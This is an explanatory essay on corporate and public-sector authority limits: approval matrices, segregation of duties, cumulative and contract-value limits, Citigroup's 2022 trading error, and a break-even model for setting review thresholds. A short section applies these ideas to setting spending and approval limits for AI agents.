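# Signing limits, approval thresholds and two-person rules, and what they teach about limiting AI agents

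## What authority limits and two-person rules are

An authority limit is a rule that sets what one member of an organization may do without someone else's agreement. A shop manager may order stock up to a set value and has to ask head office to go above it. A bank clerk may type in a large transfer, but the money does not move until a colleague releases it. No technician, however senior, may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Rules like these come from accounting, banking and the military, and each field has its own names for them, so people often use one word for different things.

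Organizations delegate authority largely because employees know things that executives don't. Graham et al. (2015), who studied how chief executives delegate decisions within companies, describe an executive who could gather that knowledge in person but, as this gets harder, considers letting employees decide. An employee may then decide badly or steal. A limit on the employee's authority caps the damage while leaving everyday decisions to the people with the knowledge to make them.

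### A small authority matrix

Many organizations write their limits down in an authority matrix, a table of which role may approve which kind of decision, up to what amount. Companies also call it a delegation of authority, or DOA. Here is one for an imaginary company with a few hundred employees. The board of directors decides on amounts above the chief executive's limits.

| Decision | Team leader | Department head | Finance director | Chief executive |
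|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase within the budget | up to $5,000 | up to $50,000 | up to $250,000 | up to $1,000,000 |
| Contract longer than one year (total value) | none | up to $25,000 | up to $150,000 | up to $1,000,000 |
| Writing off a customer's unpaid debt | none | none | up to $20,000 | up to $100,000 |

In the row for purchases, a team leader may buy anything already in the budget for up to $5,000 without asking anyone. Above that, the department head must approve purchases up to $50,000, the finance director up to $250,000, and the chief executive up to $1,000,000. The board must approve anything more expensive.

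The table needs several rows because who must approve a transaction depends on its type as well as its amount. A department head can approve spending $30,000 on laptops. A three-year cleaning contract for the same amount needs the finance director's approval, because a long commitment is harder to get out of. Writing off $30,000 that a customer owes needs the chief executive's approval, partly because write-offs can be used to hide theft.

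Each figure in the table is a signing limit, the largest amount a person or system may commit without someone else's approval. It is also a threshold, above which a stricter procedure or a higher approver is required. For example, the team leader can commit up to $5,000, and the department head's authority begins above that.

The matrix cannot stop a $6,000 order by itself. Somebody has to set up the purchasing system with the same figures, and the two can stop matching over time. *Delegation of Authority* (Dhoot, 2026), which draws on advisory work at the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, lists among the common failures approval software that doesn't match the official limits, limits that the business has outgrown, and no provision for people who are temporarily standing in for someone else. Software can enforce a limit as a hard limit, which stops the transaction, or as a soft limit,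 which warns the user but lets them continue.

A hard limit of $5,000 per purchase doesn't cap total spending. A team leader who places twenty orders of $4,900 has spent $98,000 without breaking any rule in the table. To prevent this, a company needs a cumulative limit, which caps the total committed over a period, either to one supplier or by one actor. Auditors call it splitting when someone divides one transaction into several so that each falls below a threshold. They look for it partly through bunching, an unusual number of transactions just below a threshold, which suggests that people are sizing transactions to stay under it.

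The sample matrix also covers only money. Dhoot argues that a company should extend its matrix to hiring and dismissal, lawsuits, exceptions to its own policies and other decisions where the sum is small or irrelevant. If a decision fits no row and the company has not set a default, such as "ask the chief executive", people will fall back on habit.

### Limits on amount, segregation of duties and two-person rules

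A signing limit restricts the size of a commitment but still lets one person carry out every step of it. Suppose the team leader in the table may also add suppliers to the company's list and enter invoices in its accounts. The team leader could invent a supplier, approve a bill from it for $4,900, pay the bill and record it under office supplies. Because every step is within the limit, nobody else has any reason to check.

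The usual defense against that scheme is segregation of duties, which means having different people initiate, approve and record a transaction. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, publishes the rules that federal agencies follow on this in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. GAO wants managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, which here mean deciding on a payment, holding the money or goods, and keeping the books. With these duties separated, the dishonest team leader needs a colleague in the accounts office who fails to notice or who joins in. GAO concedes that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent fraud, since two employees may act together.

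Segregation of duties applies whatever the amount, to a $40 refund as much as to a $400,000 one. Conversely, the finance director in the sample matrix could have a clear limit of $250,000 and still control every step of a transaction up to that amount.

A two-person rule is stricter and narrower. No one may be alone with a critical object or act on it alone, and both people must be present and able to spot a wrong act. They may have the same job and rank, which would not count as segregation of duties. Both must know the work, so a guard who cannot tell a correct procedure from sabotage does not qualify as the second person. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, where a limit on amount makes no sense because misuse of even one weapon is unacceptable, and where checking afterwards would be too late.

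Second approval, also called the four-eyes principle, lies between these devices and is the general term for any rule that another party must agree before an action takes effect. Its most common form in payments is dual authorization, or maker-checker, in which one person enters the payment and another releases it. This resembles a two-person rule, but the person who releases the payment may be in another city, look at it hours later and see only what is on the screen. If the first person copied the details from a forged invoice, the second may check the payment against the same invoice and find that everything agrees. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks. It is the main reason the number of approvers is a poor measure of safety.

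### General and specific authorization

For any of these devices, management also has to choose whether someone reviews each case or only the rule. The standard terms for this choice appear in American law. In 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, chiefly to stop companies from bribing foreign officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)*, Congress did this partly by amending section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Since then, companies that register their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, have had to keep accurate books and maintain a system of internal accounting controls.

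Section 78m(b)(2)(B) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2015) requires a company's controls to give reasonable assurances that "transactions are executed in accordance with management's general or specific authorization". The same requirement applies to access to the company's assets.

Congress did not define the two kinds of authorization there. In ordinary accounting use, a general authorization is a rule that management approves once to cover every transaction that fits its terms. A specific authorization is a decision about one transaction. When the team leader buys a $3,000 printer, the matrix itself is the authorization. When the company wants a $2 million machine, the board votes on that purchase. Most of the table lies between these cases. For example, the department head gives specific approval for a $30,000 purchase, using a general power granted by the matrix. A matrix is therefore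 a general authorization that also sets when a specific one is needed.

A general authorization can carry conditions other than an amount, so a company can breach it without overspending. An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, describes an SEC order about a company buying back its own shares. The board had authorized buybacks only through trading plans that complied with SEC Rule 10b5-1. The company traded repeatedly under plans that the SEC considered deficient, and it had no reasonable procedure for checking them against the rule. The SEC therefore found a violation of the internal accounting controls provision.

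The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act does not say how large a signing limit should be. Congress explained "reasonable assurances" as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The US Department of Justice and the SEC say in the second edition of their *Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* that the Act prescribes no particular set of controls. They expect a company to fit its controls to its products, its workforce, its dealings with governments and the corruption risk in the countries where it works, so a bank and a manufacturer will have different controls.

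Paragraph (5) of the same subsection bars anyone from knowingly circumventing a company's internal accounting controls. Congress allowed criminal liability for this, but not for merely failing to have good controls. Splitting an order to get under a signing limit seems to be an example of circumvention, at least where the limit is part of a registered company's accounting controls.

The guide also has a case that shows why approvals need a record. From 2001 to 2007 a German manufacturer made about $1.36 billion in payments through slush funds, cash desks and intermediaries, $805.5 million of it as bribes and the rest for unknown purposes. Employees put the authorizations for some of these payments on sticky notes and later removed the notes so that nobody could find out who had approved the payments.

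### What the standards ask, and how many companies have a matrix

The framework auditors cite most often comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private American body. COSO asks management to establish appropriate authorities and responsibilities under the board's oversight, and to segregate incompatible duties or, where that is not practical, use other controls. GAO asks much the same of federal agencies in the 2025 revision of its Green Book, which took effect with fiscal year 2026. It tells managers to consider preventive controls, which stop bad transactions, before detective controls, which find them afterwards. State and local governments and nonprofits may also adopt the book, according to GAO's *The Green Book*.

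The allowance for small organizations is sensible because an office with one bookkeeper cannot split three duties among three people, but its owner can open the bank statement every month. GAO also considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. This is an argument for setting hard limits in software rather than relying on employees to remember a policy.

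The accounting firm EY surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance, an American association of corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, jointly with the Society. Nearly 90% of respondents reported that their companies had a delegation-of-authority policy. The sample was more than 200 members, including chief legal officers, general counsels and corporate secretaries (*Ernst & Young LLP and the Society for Corporate Governance release*, 2025). The share among all companies is probably a good deal lower, because the respondents are the people who tend to write such policies, and their organizations care enough about governance to join an association for it.

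A policy is also not always a matrix. In EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency*, 54% of respondents prefer a memo and a matrix together, and 65% include signatories, the people who may sign on the company's behalf. The weak spots are more interesting:

- 49% have no formal materiality policy, that is, no settled statement of how large a matter must be before it counts as important.
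- 40% hold regular training on changes to the policy, and 36% name insufficient training as their top challenge.

A company that fills in every cell of its matrix without a materiality policy will struggle to explain why the department head's limit is $50,000 and not $30,000.

APQC, a benchmarking organization, surveyed 311 financial professionals and found that 59% of organizations concentrate decisions at the executive level, 21% let middle and regional managers decide within their scope, and 20% mix the two. EY's 73% figure for central management of the authority policy measures who looks after the document, not how much authority is delegated.

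Approvals can become concentrated at the top by accident. Dhoot describes a fast-growing private company that had no overall matrix of approval limits. Its limits were scattered across separate policies, staff sought approvals that no rule required, and routine purchases ended up with the chief financial officer. Dhoot concludes that the extra signatures, which management saw as stronger control, caused delay "without necessarily creating better control". After a redesign that set money thresholds and rules on when two people must approve jointly, far fewer decisions went to the top. This account is an illustration and weak evidence, because the client is unnamed, there are no figures, and Crowe sells this kind of advice. The mechanism is still believable, since an executive who signs everything cannot read everything.

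### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as placing orders or changing files. A company that connects one to its purchasing system must decide what the agent may do without asking, just as it does with a new team leader.

Ordinary software has long acted under general authorization. A stock system that reorders paper when the shelf runs low follows a rule that management approved once, and it cannot order anything else. An agent may be told only to "keep the office supplied" and then choose the supplier, quantity and price, so approving the agent is not the same as approving what it buys. The 1977 wording does not depend on who or what carries out a transaction. On a plain reading, a registered company would need either a general authorization wide enough to cover its agent's purchases or a person's specific authorization for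 each one.

A company could start by adding a column for the agent to the matrix above, with a signing limit of, say, $500. A team leader places perhaps ten orders a week, but an agent could place hundreds in an hour, so the cumulative limit would matter far more than the limit on each order. Many of an agent's actions, such as deleting a folder or sending a customer list to the wrong address, have no price, so the signing limit would not cover them. If the company has a second agent check the first, and both run on the same model, a forged invoice that gets past one may well get past the other. Developers have begun to build limits and approval prompts into their agents, but the company still has to decide which actions need a person's approval and who should give it.

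## Choosing what a limit counts

Whoever writes a $5,000 signing limit has to decide what the $5,000 measures, because the same figure can allow very different things at two companies. The limit could apply to the price on one invoice, a person's spending in a month, the cost of a contract over its whole life, or the most the organization could lose if the deal went wrong.

Even a limit on a single purchase needs to define what counts as the price. Liverpool Women's NHS Foundation Trust's *Scheme of Delegation Schedule* (2025) includes any value added tax the trust cannot reclaim in every threshold. If the trust can reclaim none of the tax, a quote of £9,000 before tax counts as £10,800 at the standard UK rate of 20%, which crosses a £10,000 threshold.

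### One transaction, or everything over a period

Limits on a single transaction are popular because the approver can see the amount on the page and software can check it without any other information. At Dartmouth, an American college, the *Signature and Requisition Authority Policy* allows departments to let employees make certain card purchases, generally for under $5,000 each.

As with the team leader's twenty orders, such a limit doesn't cap the number of purchases. A buyer who makes 100 purchases of exactly $5,000 each commits $500,000, and can do so with separate, genuine purchases, without splitting a larger one.

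The problem is just as large at the top of a company. NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance staff, published an anonymous exchange in which one member described a company with revenue below $5 billion, where the chief executive and finance chief could approve up to $25 million per expense. Ten approvals at that limit in a year would commit $250 million, over 5% of revenue, without a board vote. The member argued that the board would probably know about anything bigger than $25 million anyway. That gives some reassurance about a single expense above the limit, but not about ten that each fall within it.

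A cumulative limit closes this gap, provided it adds up the right things. If the company with the $5,000 limit also caps spending at $20,000 per supplier per month, the buyer can still spend $500,000 in a month by using 25 suppliers. A cap of $50,000 a month on the buyer's total spending would stop the buyer after ten $5,000 purchases.

Caps per counterparty are used to stop someone from favoring one outsider. *Delegation of Powers* (2026), the approval matrix of SJVN, a government-controlled Indian power company, lets the chairman settle disputes over surcharges on electricity bills up to ₹1 million per customer per year. That clause doesn't limit the total across all customers.

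The London-listed publisher Future plc uses both kinds of limit. Its *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025) requires board approval for any purchase or sale of assets above £250,000, and for any that takes the total between board meetings above £1 million. Executives can therefore make four £250,000 deals between meetings without board approval.

A running total works only if somebody keeps it and it includes the company card, the purchasing system and any contracts that people signed on paper. If the total restarts on a fixed date, a buyer can spend a full month's allowance on January 31 and another on February 1. Counting the last 30 days instead prevents that. The length of the period should also depend on how fast the spender can act, because a program that can place a hundred orders in a minute could use up a monthly cap in that minute.

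Many organizations use the budget as their cumulative limit. Royal Roads University in Canada, for example, lets budget holders spend within their budgets, subject to a limit on each transaction (*Signing Authority*, 2023). But a budget covers a whole year, so it does little to limit how fast someone spends early in the year.

For loans, SJVN counts the amount outstanding. Its chairman needs higher approval if long-term borrowing for purposes other than working capital exceeds ₹2 billion at any time, and repaying a loan makes room for another. This suits loans, which the company will repay, but it would act as a lifetime cap on ordinary purchases, since that money isn't repaid.

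### The full value of a commitment

A contract that runs for years can be valued in more than one way. Suppose an organization hires a software supplier for three years at $100,000 a year, with the right to leave without charge after the first year and options to renew for two more years at the same price. The contract is worth $100,000 if the organization counts only what it has committed to pay, and $500,000 if it counts every year the contract could run.

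Idaho State University's *Contract Approval and Execution* counts the value of the initial period plus any options to renew or to buy more, which comes to $500,000. *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026), from the British wallpaper and fabric company Sanderson Design Group, multiplies the yearly commitment by the part of the term that the company cannot cancel, which comes to $100,000. Staff at Sprouts, an American grocery chain, fill in a *Contract Review Coversheet* (2023) for each contract, and its top value band depends on "committed or expected" spending. A manager there who expects to keep the contract for all three years would arrive at $300,000.

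Idaho State's definition is hard to evade, but it sends contracts up the hierarchy because of options that the university may never use. Sanderson's definition reflects what the company has actually promised, but it misses contracts that nobody gets round to cancelling. For example, a £240,000-a-year contract that either side may end each year stays below Sanderson's £250,000 threshold for a material contract, even if it runs for ten years and costs £2.4 million.

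Counting by the year has a similar effect. UNT System's older *Delegation of Authority for Contracts and Agreements* required the regents who govern a group of public universities in Texas to approve contracts worth $1 million or more, counting all extensions and renewals. UNT System's *Contract Liaison Procedures* (2025), which staff now follow, requires a vote on contracts worth more than $5 million in the current fiscal year or, for multi-year contracts, more than $2 million a year. A ten-year contract at $1.9 million a year is worth $19 million, and on those two tests it needs no vote. The new rule presumably spares the regents much routine paperwork, but extra years on a multi-year contract no longer bring it closer to needing approval, as they do in the sample matrix.

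Contracts can also grow after they are approved. SJVN applies its limits to the original contract value, which on its own would encourage people to start small and add work later, so it caps additions separately. For contracts that the board approved, the chairman needs higher approval once changes together raise the value by more than 25% or ₹1.5 billion, whichever is less. Baltic Classifieds Group, a listed company that runs advertising websites, has a simpler rule. Its *Schedule of Matters to be Reserved for the Board* requires board approval for any supplier contract, including amendments, above €200,000 in committed value over its term, whether as one transaction or a series of related ones, though someone still has to judge which transactions are related.

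### The largest possible loss

Some commitments cost little or nothing when signed but a great deal if things go badly. A company that guarantees a partner's bank loan pays nothing when it signs. An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, can be in the small print of a cheap contract. Sprouts doesn't require legal review for contracts under $25,000, and a vice president may sign them without anyone's prior approval. If a $20,000 contract contained an unlimited indemnity, the coversheet's value bands would treat it like any other $20,000 contract.

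Baltic Classifieds Group sends guarantees and indemnities to its board if they fall outside the ordinary course of business or exceed €200,000 in value. The *Contingent Liability Approval Framework* from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, covers contingent liabilities, which are promises to pay only if some event happens. It requires departments to get the Treasury's consent for those that exceed their delegated limits or are unusual, though not usually for those in the normal course of business.

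Contingent liabilities receive this care because the sums can be large. UK Government Investments' *Annual Report on the UK Government's Contingent Liabilities* (2023) describes a specialist team that had helped departments with over 100 new contingent liabilities in two years. Around 20% of these had a quantified maximum exposure of more than £1 billion.

Possible loss is the most logical thing to count and probably the hardest. Often there is no maximum. *Contingent Liabilities*, a presentation to FRAB, the board that advises the Treasury on financial reporting, has a checklist for new liabilities that includes the maximum size "if any". Even when a maximum exists, it doesn't reflect how likely the loss is. A £1 billion guarantee with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being called has an expected cost of £1 million, but it would need the same approval as a £1 billion guarantee that the government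 will almost certainly have to pay.

Future plc counts expected loss in one narrow case. Its board must approve any product launch or other activity with a planned net loss above £750,000 in the first twelve months. This catches ventures that look cheap to start but expensive to run. However, the plan normally comes from the people who want the launch, and executives can approve a planned loss of £740,000 without the board, even if the actual loss turns out to be £3 million.

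### Whether the act can be undone

Suppose an employee orders $40,000 of office chairs by mistake and the supplier allows cancellation until the next morning. The mistake costs nothing if someone notices it that afternoon. A $4,000 transfer to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within the hour, yet under a limit based on amount, the chair order counts as ten times more dangerous.

Sanderson's non-cancellable term comes close to counting this directly, since money that the company can still decline to spend doesn't enter the total. Other organizations pick out features that make an act hard to reverse:

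- Sprouts requires its chief financial officer to approve any contract with a prepayment above $500,000, because a buyer who has already paid has lost the simplest remedy, which is to withhold the money.
- Future plc sends leases of five years or more to its board, and shorter ones of three to five years only if the total rent reaches £2 million.

Reversibility is hard to put in a table because it depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake as well as on the terms of the deal. A right to cancel within 24 hours rarely helps a company that checks its orders once a week. The designer therefore needs to know how long an act stays reversible and how long a mistake normally goes unnoticed. If mistakes normally go unnoticed for longer than the act stays reversible, the act should be classed as irreversible.

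Waiting for approval can do irreversible harm as well. SJVN lets an officer use powers up to two levels above their own if they face an urgent threat to its assets or revenue and cannot reach a superior. The officer must record the urgency and seek approval within 14 days. The exception does not cover changes to contract terms, or payments to contractors or employees that can wait. These exclusions are sensible, because the money may well be gone by the time a superior reviews the decision. The exception should cover only cases where delay would have cost more.

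### Categories that need approval at any amount

The harm from some acts has little to do with the sum involved. A political donation of £50 can embarrass a company as much as one of £50,000, so Future plc reserves all political donations for its board. Baltic Classifieds Group does the same with contracts in which a director has an interest, because the concern is who benefits. At SJVN, the chairman may not agree to a foreign collaboration or sell land or buildings on his own authority, whatever the amount.

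SJVN's rules on write-offs combine category and amount. The chairman may write off stores and equipment up to a net loss of ₹50 million in each case, but missing cash only up to ₹50,000. The first limit is a thousand times the second, presumably because equipment can wear out or become obsolete, whereas missing cash has usually been taken by someone. A category can also raise a limit. The University of Oregon's *Delegation of Contract Signature Authority* allows the controller to sign agreements worth up to $2 million in general and up to $5 million if they concern the university's banking.

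Fixed lists of categories are easy to apply, but they miss whatever their writers did not foresee. The British Treasury therefore also uses an open category. It lets departments approve spending below set amounts, but HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive* (2026) excludes any proposal that fits one of those three words. Spending is repercussive if it creates pressure for similar payments elsewhere in government. In England the rule also covers academies, state schools that run independently of local councils. According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Academy Trust Handbook 2026*, an exit package with a confidentiality agreement counts as novel, contentious or repercussive.

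The weak point is that someone has to recognize the novel case. The Treasury gives that job to each department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending. If the officer gets it wrong, the National Audit Office, which audits the government, directs the department to seek approval retrospectively, but the department may have spent the money by then. The Treasury has tried to leave less to judgement. The guidance with HM Treasury's *Novel, contentious or repercussive spending* (2026) gives examples that officials should always treat as novel, contentious or repercussive. For certain kinds of spending, HM Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance* also puts any transaction that fails any of the agreed criteria in that category, so the department must get approval before it commits itself.

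I think reversing the default is better, because an official who is unsure then has to ask. The drawback is that harmless cases that miss one criterion have to wait in a queue.

### Three published matrices compared

A state-controlled power company, a university system and a listed publisher use quite different terms to define which decisions the chief executive can make and which must go to a higher body.

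| Organization | A decision goes above the chief executive when | What the limit counts |
|---|---|---|
| SJVN | a works contract exceeds ₹2 billion, or later changes to a board-approved contract exceed 25% or ₹1.5 billion | original value, then the sum of all additions |
| UNT System | a contract exceeds $5 million in the current fiscal year, or $2 million a year if it runs for several years | spending per year |
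| Future plc | an asset deal exceeds £250,000, or such deals exceed £1 million between board meetings | price of one deal, and a running total |

SJVN's limits suit a company that builds power stations, where the main risk is that a contract grows. Future plc buys and sells assets, so its limits guard against a series of medium-sized deals. UNT System's rule is the easiest to apply, but it leaves the most uncounted.

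SJVN is also the most careful about definitions, though its definition of the limit on arbitration awards leaves a gap. The chairman may accept an award of up to ₹300 million, excluding interest and legal costs, so an award of ₹290 million stays within the limit even if years of interest double the bill. SJVN partly makes up for this by having such cases reported to the board afterwards when the total passes ₹100 million.

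In Future plc's schedule, the problem is that two limits overlap. One clause reserves asset purchases above £250,000 for the board, and another reserves capital expenditure above £2 million. A £1 million printing press seems to need board approval under the first clause but not the second. Perhaps "assets" in the first clause means things like magazine titles, but a manager has to guess. A matrix that counts several quantities needs a rule that people follow the strictest limit that applies.

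### Hard and soft limits in Citigroup's trading error

A limit on the right quantity does little if the software lets people click past it. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

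Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm about £61.6 million between them. FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the order:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | not stated | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
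| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold, across nearly all the accepted orders | 283 in part | $1.4 billion |

The sales took about 14 minutes, coincided with a brief fall in several European share indices and cost the firm $48 million.

The entry system had a soft limit of $50 million and a hard limit of $2 billion on the order for each stock. The basket as a whole had a soft limit of $100 million and no hard limit, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013.

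According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the order set off 711 warnings, 65 of them hard. They appeared in a single pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could choose between "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. The one warning about the whole basket would have been the most useful, but it gave no value because a data feed was down.

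Better-designed warnings would have helped, but perhaps not enough. After the pop-up, the trader saw a final confirmation screen with the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and clicked "OK". The same missing data had earlier made another field show minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale, and someone who has just seen the expected number is unlikely to check the next screen closely.

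The hard limit applied to each stock separately, so it worked as designed and still let $196 billion through, just as a $5,000 limit lets $500,000 through. With 349 stocks at up to $2 billion each, it allowed a basket of up to $698 billion. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the whole basket would have cancelled the entire order.

Soft limits are still useful because a large order is sometimes correct, and a warning is less disruptive than a refusal. They work best when warnings are rare and each one requires its own decision. An organization needs a hard limit on the total to prevent a loss it cannot accept.

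Within two weeks Citigroup had cut the hard limit per stock to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit for the whole basket. The new per-stock limit alone would still allow an $87 billion basket. The basket limit would have stopped the May 2 order, but it is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would not stop an error that turned $58 million into $3 billion.

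## Setting the amount

Once an organization has decided what a limit counts, it has to set the amount. The sample matrix lets a team leader spend $5,000 without asking, but the figure could as easily have been $500 or $50,000. One way to choose is to find the amount above which reviewing a purchase saves more than it costs.

### The break-even amount

Suppose a manager reviews each purchase before it goes ahead. Each review costs c, including the manager's time and the cost of waiting. It saves money only if the purchase is bad and the manager stops it. A bad purchase is one the company would not have made if it had known all the facts, for instance because the price is inflated or the supplier doesn't exist.

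Call the amount A, the chance that the purchase is bad q, the share of the money that a bad purchase loses s, and the chance that the reviewer stops a bad purchase d. On average the review saves q × s × d × A, so it pays when

q·s·d·A > c

Dividing both sides by q·s·d gives the break-even amount, A*:

A* = c / (q·s·d)

For example, say a review costs $60, one purchase in a hundred is bad, a bad purchase loses half its value, and reviewers stop 60% of the bad ones. Then q·s·d is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.003, so a review saves 0.3% of the amount on average. Dividing $60 by 0.003 gives a break-even amount of $20,000. Reviewing a $5,000 purchase would save $15 and cost $60, while reviewing a $100,000 purchase would save $300.

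The answer moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| Reviewers stop only 10% of bad purchases | $120,000 |
| A review costs $300 | $100,000 |
| A bad purchase loses all the money | $10,000 |
| Four purchases in a hundred are bad | $5,000 |

The team leader's $5,000 limit would therefore make sense at a company with a lot of bad purchases or very cheap reviews.

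If reviewers stop only 10% of bad purchases, most reviews below $120,000 waste money. A company whose approvers catch very little should therefore improve the reviews or do fewer of them, rather than lower the limit so that approvers see more purchases.

The total cost of review depends on the number of purchases. If the company makes 1,000 purchases of $5,000 in a year, reviewing them all costs $60,000 and saves $15,000. If it also makes 20 purchases of $100,000, reviewing those costs $1,200 and saves $6,000.

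A company can estimate q and s by thoroughly checking a random sample of past purchases, but the estimates will be rough at best. If 1% of purchases are bad, a sample of 300 will contain about three bad ones, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The formula can therefore help a company choose between $5,000 and $50,000, but not between $20,000 and $22,000. Estimating d is harder, because the company has to know what its reviewers missed.

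The formula also treats a $1 million loss as a hundred times as bad as a $10,000 loss. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt a company, the company should set its limits lower than the formula suggests.

### Delay, carelessness and repeated reviews

The example assumes that a review costs $60 whatever the size of the purchase. That is reasonable for the manager's time, but delay often costs more on larger purchases. A late $2 million machine usually holds up more work than a late printer.

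Suppose each day of waiting costs the company 0.1% of the purchase's value, on top of the $60. A one-day wait cuts the net saving from 0.3% to 0.2% of the amount and raises the break-even amount to $30,000. With a two-day wait, the break-even amount is $60,000. A three-day wait uses up the whole saving, so the review doesn't pay at any amount. Raising the threshold can't fix a review that slow, because even large purchases lose as much from waiting as they gain from the check.

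Reviews also change how buyers behave beforehand. Some won't try to steal if they know someone will look. Others take less care because they expect the approver to catch mistakes. If 1% of purchases would be bad without a review and the review deters half of those, the break-even amount in the example falls from $20,000 to $15,000. If the review makes buyers careless and doubles the bad purchases to 2%, the break-even amount rises to $60,000. At 2.5% the review saves nothing, because as many bad purchases get past the reviewer as buyers would have made without a review.

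Adding another approver raises the break-even amount again, since that person can only catch what the previous one missed. If the finance director stops 60% of bad purchases, only about 0.4% of the purchases that reach the chief executive are bad. If the chief executive also stops 60% of those, and each review costs $300, the break-even amount is $250,000, which is also the amount above which the sample matrix sends purchases to the chief executive. The calculation probably overstates the value of the extra review, because a mistake the finance director missed is likely to be hard to spot.

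### What an approver higher up can know

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) explains why an approver may have little effect. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is actual control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A chief executive with 200 requests to approve has formal authority over all of them but will mostly sign what subordinates recommend, so the subordinates have real authority.

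When an executive looks into every request and often overrules people, subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to find out which option is best. Delegating gives up some control in exchange for more initiative, and it works best when the subordinate wants roughly what the organization wants.

There is some direct evidence that information gets lost as it moves up a hierarchy. Liberti and Mian (2006), in *Estimating The Effect Of Hierarchies On Information Use*, examined the files of 424 companies that applied for loans at a large multinational bank in Argentina. A loan officer collected objective information, such as the applicant's return on assets, and gave subjective grades, such as an "A" for professionalism. Depending on the applicant, the decision could go through up to five levels of the bank.

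When people higher up made the decision, the size of the loan depended less on the subjective grades and more on the objective figures. The change happened suddenly, around the point where the decision left the local branch. Officers at the bottom two levels always worked in the branch, and officers at the top two always worked elsewhere. Officers at the middle level sometimes worked in the branch and sometimes outside it, and the subjective grades lost their influence at that level only when the officer was outside. The grades lost less influence when an experienced loan officer had written them, perhaps because senior staff had learned what that officer meant by an "A".

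One objection is that the bank may have sent large, established companies up the hierarchy, and that subjective impressions matter less for such companies. Liberti and Mian found that their result held after they controlled for the characteristics, such as size and industry, that the bank's rules used to assign applicants. It also held when they dropped companies close to the boundary between levels, which might have adjusted their figures to get a particular approver, and when they compared applications handled by the same loan officer.

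The study suggests which bad decisions distant approvers will miss, but it doesn't prove that they made worse loans, because it is about how lenders at a single bank used information. A finance director in another city can see that a quote is over budget, but can't see that the supplier's workshop looked abandoned when the buyer visited. For mistakes like that, d gets smaller as the approver gets further away, and a department head down the corridor may be a better reviewer than the chief executive.

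### The threshold in US federal contracts

*Rules versus discretion in public procurement* (Carril, 2021) gives probably the best estimate of where a threshold should be. Contracting officers, who buy for US federal agencies, may use simplified procedures for contracts below a set value. Above that value, they must follow a longer process with much more oversight. Congress set this simplified acquisition threshold at $100,000 in 1994, and the government raised it to $150,000 from the start of fiscal year 2011.

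Carril studied federal contracts awarded between 2006 and 2016. Unusually many were just below the threshold, and few were just above it. Several checks suggested that officials were buying less to stay under the threshold, and not only splitting large contracts.

Carril estimated what purchases would have looked like after 2011 if the threshold had stayed at $100,000. The higher threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, or 7.5% of the contracts between $50,000 and $300,000, and raised spending by $546 million a year. Before the change, officials seem to have wanted these purchases but decided they weren't worth the paperwork. A company that counts only the time its approvers spend will miss these lost purchases, because a purchase that nobody requests leaves no record.

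Contracts under the stricter rules also had more cost overruns, delays and later changes, and agencies terminated them more often. They were more likely to come at the very end of the fiscal year, when agencies rush to use up their budgets. Carril argues that differences between the kinds of contract on each side of the threshold can't explain most of this.

Carril then built a model with two types of official. Aligned officials try to get the best deal for the government, while misaligned ones overpay because they are corrupt or simply inefficient. Strict rules stop misaligned officials from wasting money, but the rules also impose costs on everyone and make aligned officials' contracts worse. The model fits the data best when aligned officials lead over 82% of transactions and complying with the rules costs an average of $12,800 per contract. With those values, the best threshold for the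 government would be $345,000.

These numbers are roughly consistent with the break-even formula. If the stricter process costs $12,800 and breaks even at $345,000, it must save about 3.7% of the contract's value. If misaligned officials lead up to 18% of transactions and the rules stop all of their waste, those officials would have to waste about a fifth of the money in their contracts, which seems high but not absurd. This is only a sanity check, because Carril's model includes things the formula leaves out, such as purchases that officials give up on.

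A company shouldn't copy the $345,000 figure for its own signing limits, because the study used the cost of a full federal contracting procedure, and a manager's signature is hundreds of times cheaper. Conversely, a company with the error rates in the $20,000 example would need contracts of over $4 million to justify a $12,800 procedure.

The estimate could also be off in either direction:

- The model assumes that strict rules stop all the waste by misaligned officials. If the rules stop only some of it, the best threshold is higher.
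- The 82% figure depends on contracts getting worse because of the rules. If harder contracts tend to end up above the threshold anyway, the rules are less to blame than the model implies and the best threshold is lower.

The model also uses the officials' view of what a purchase is worth. Citizens might not think the 4,000 extra contracts were worth $546 million.

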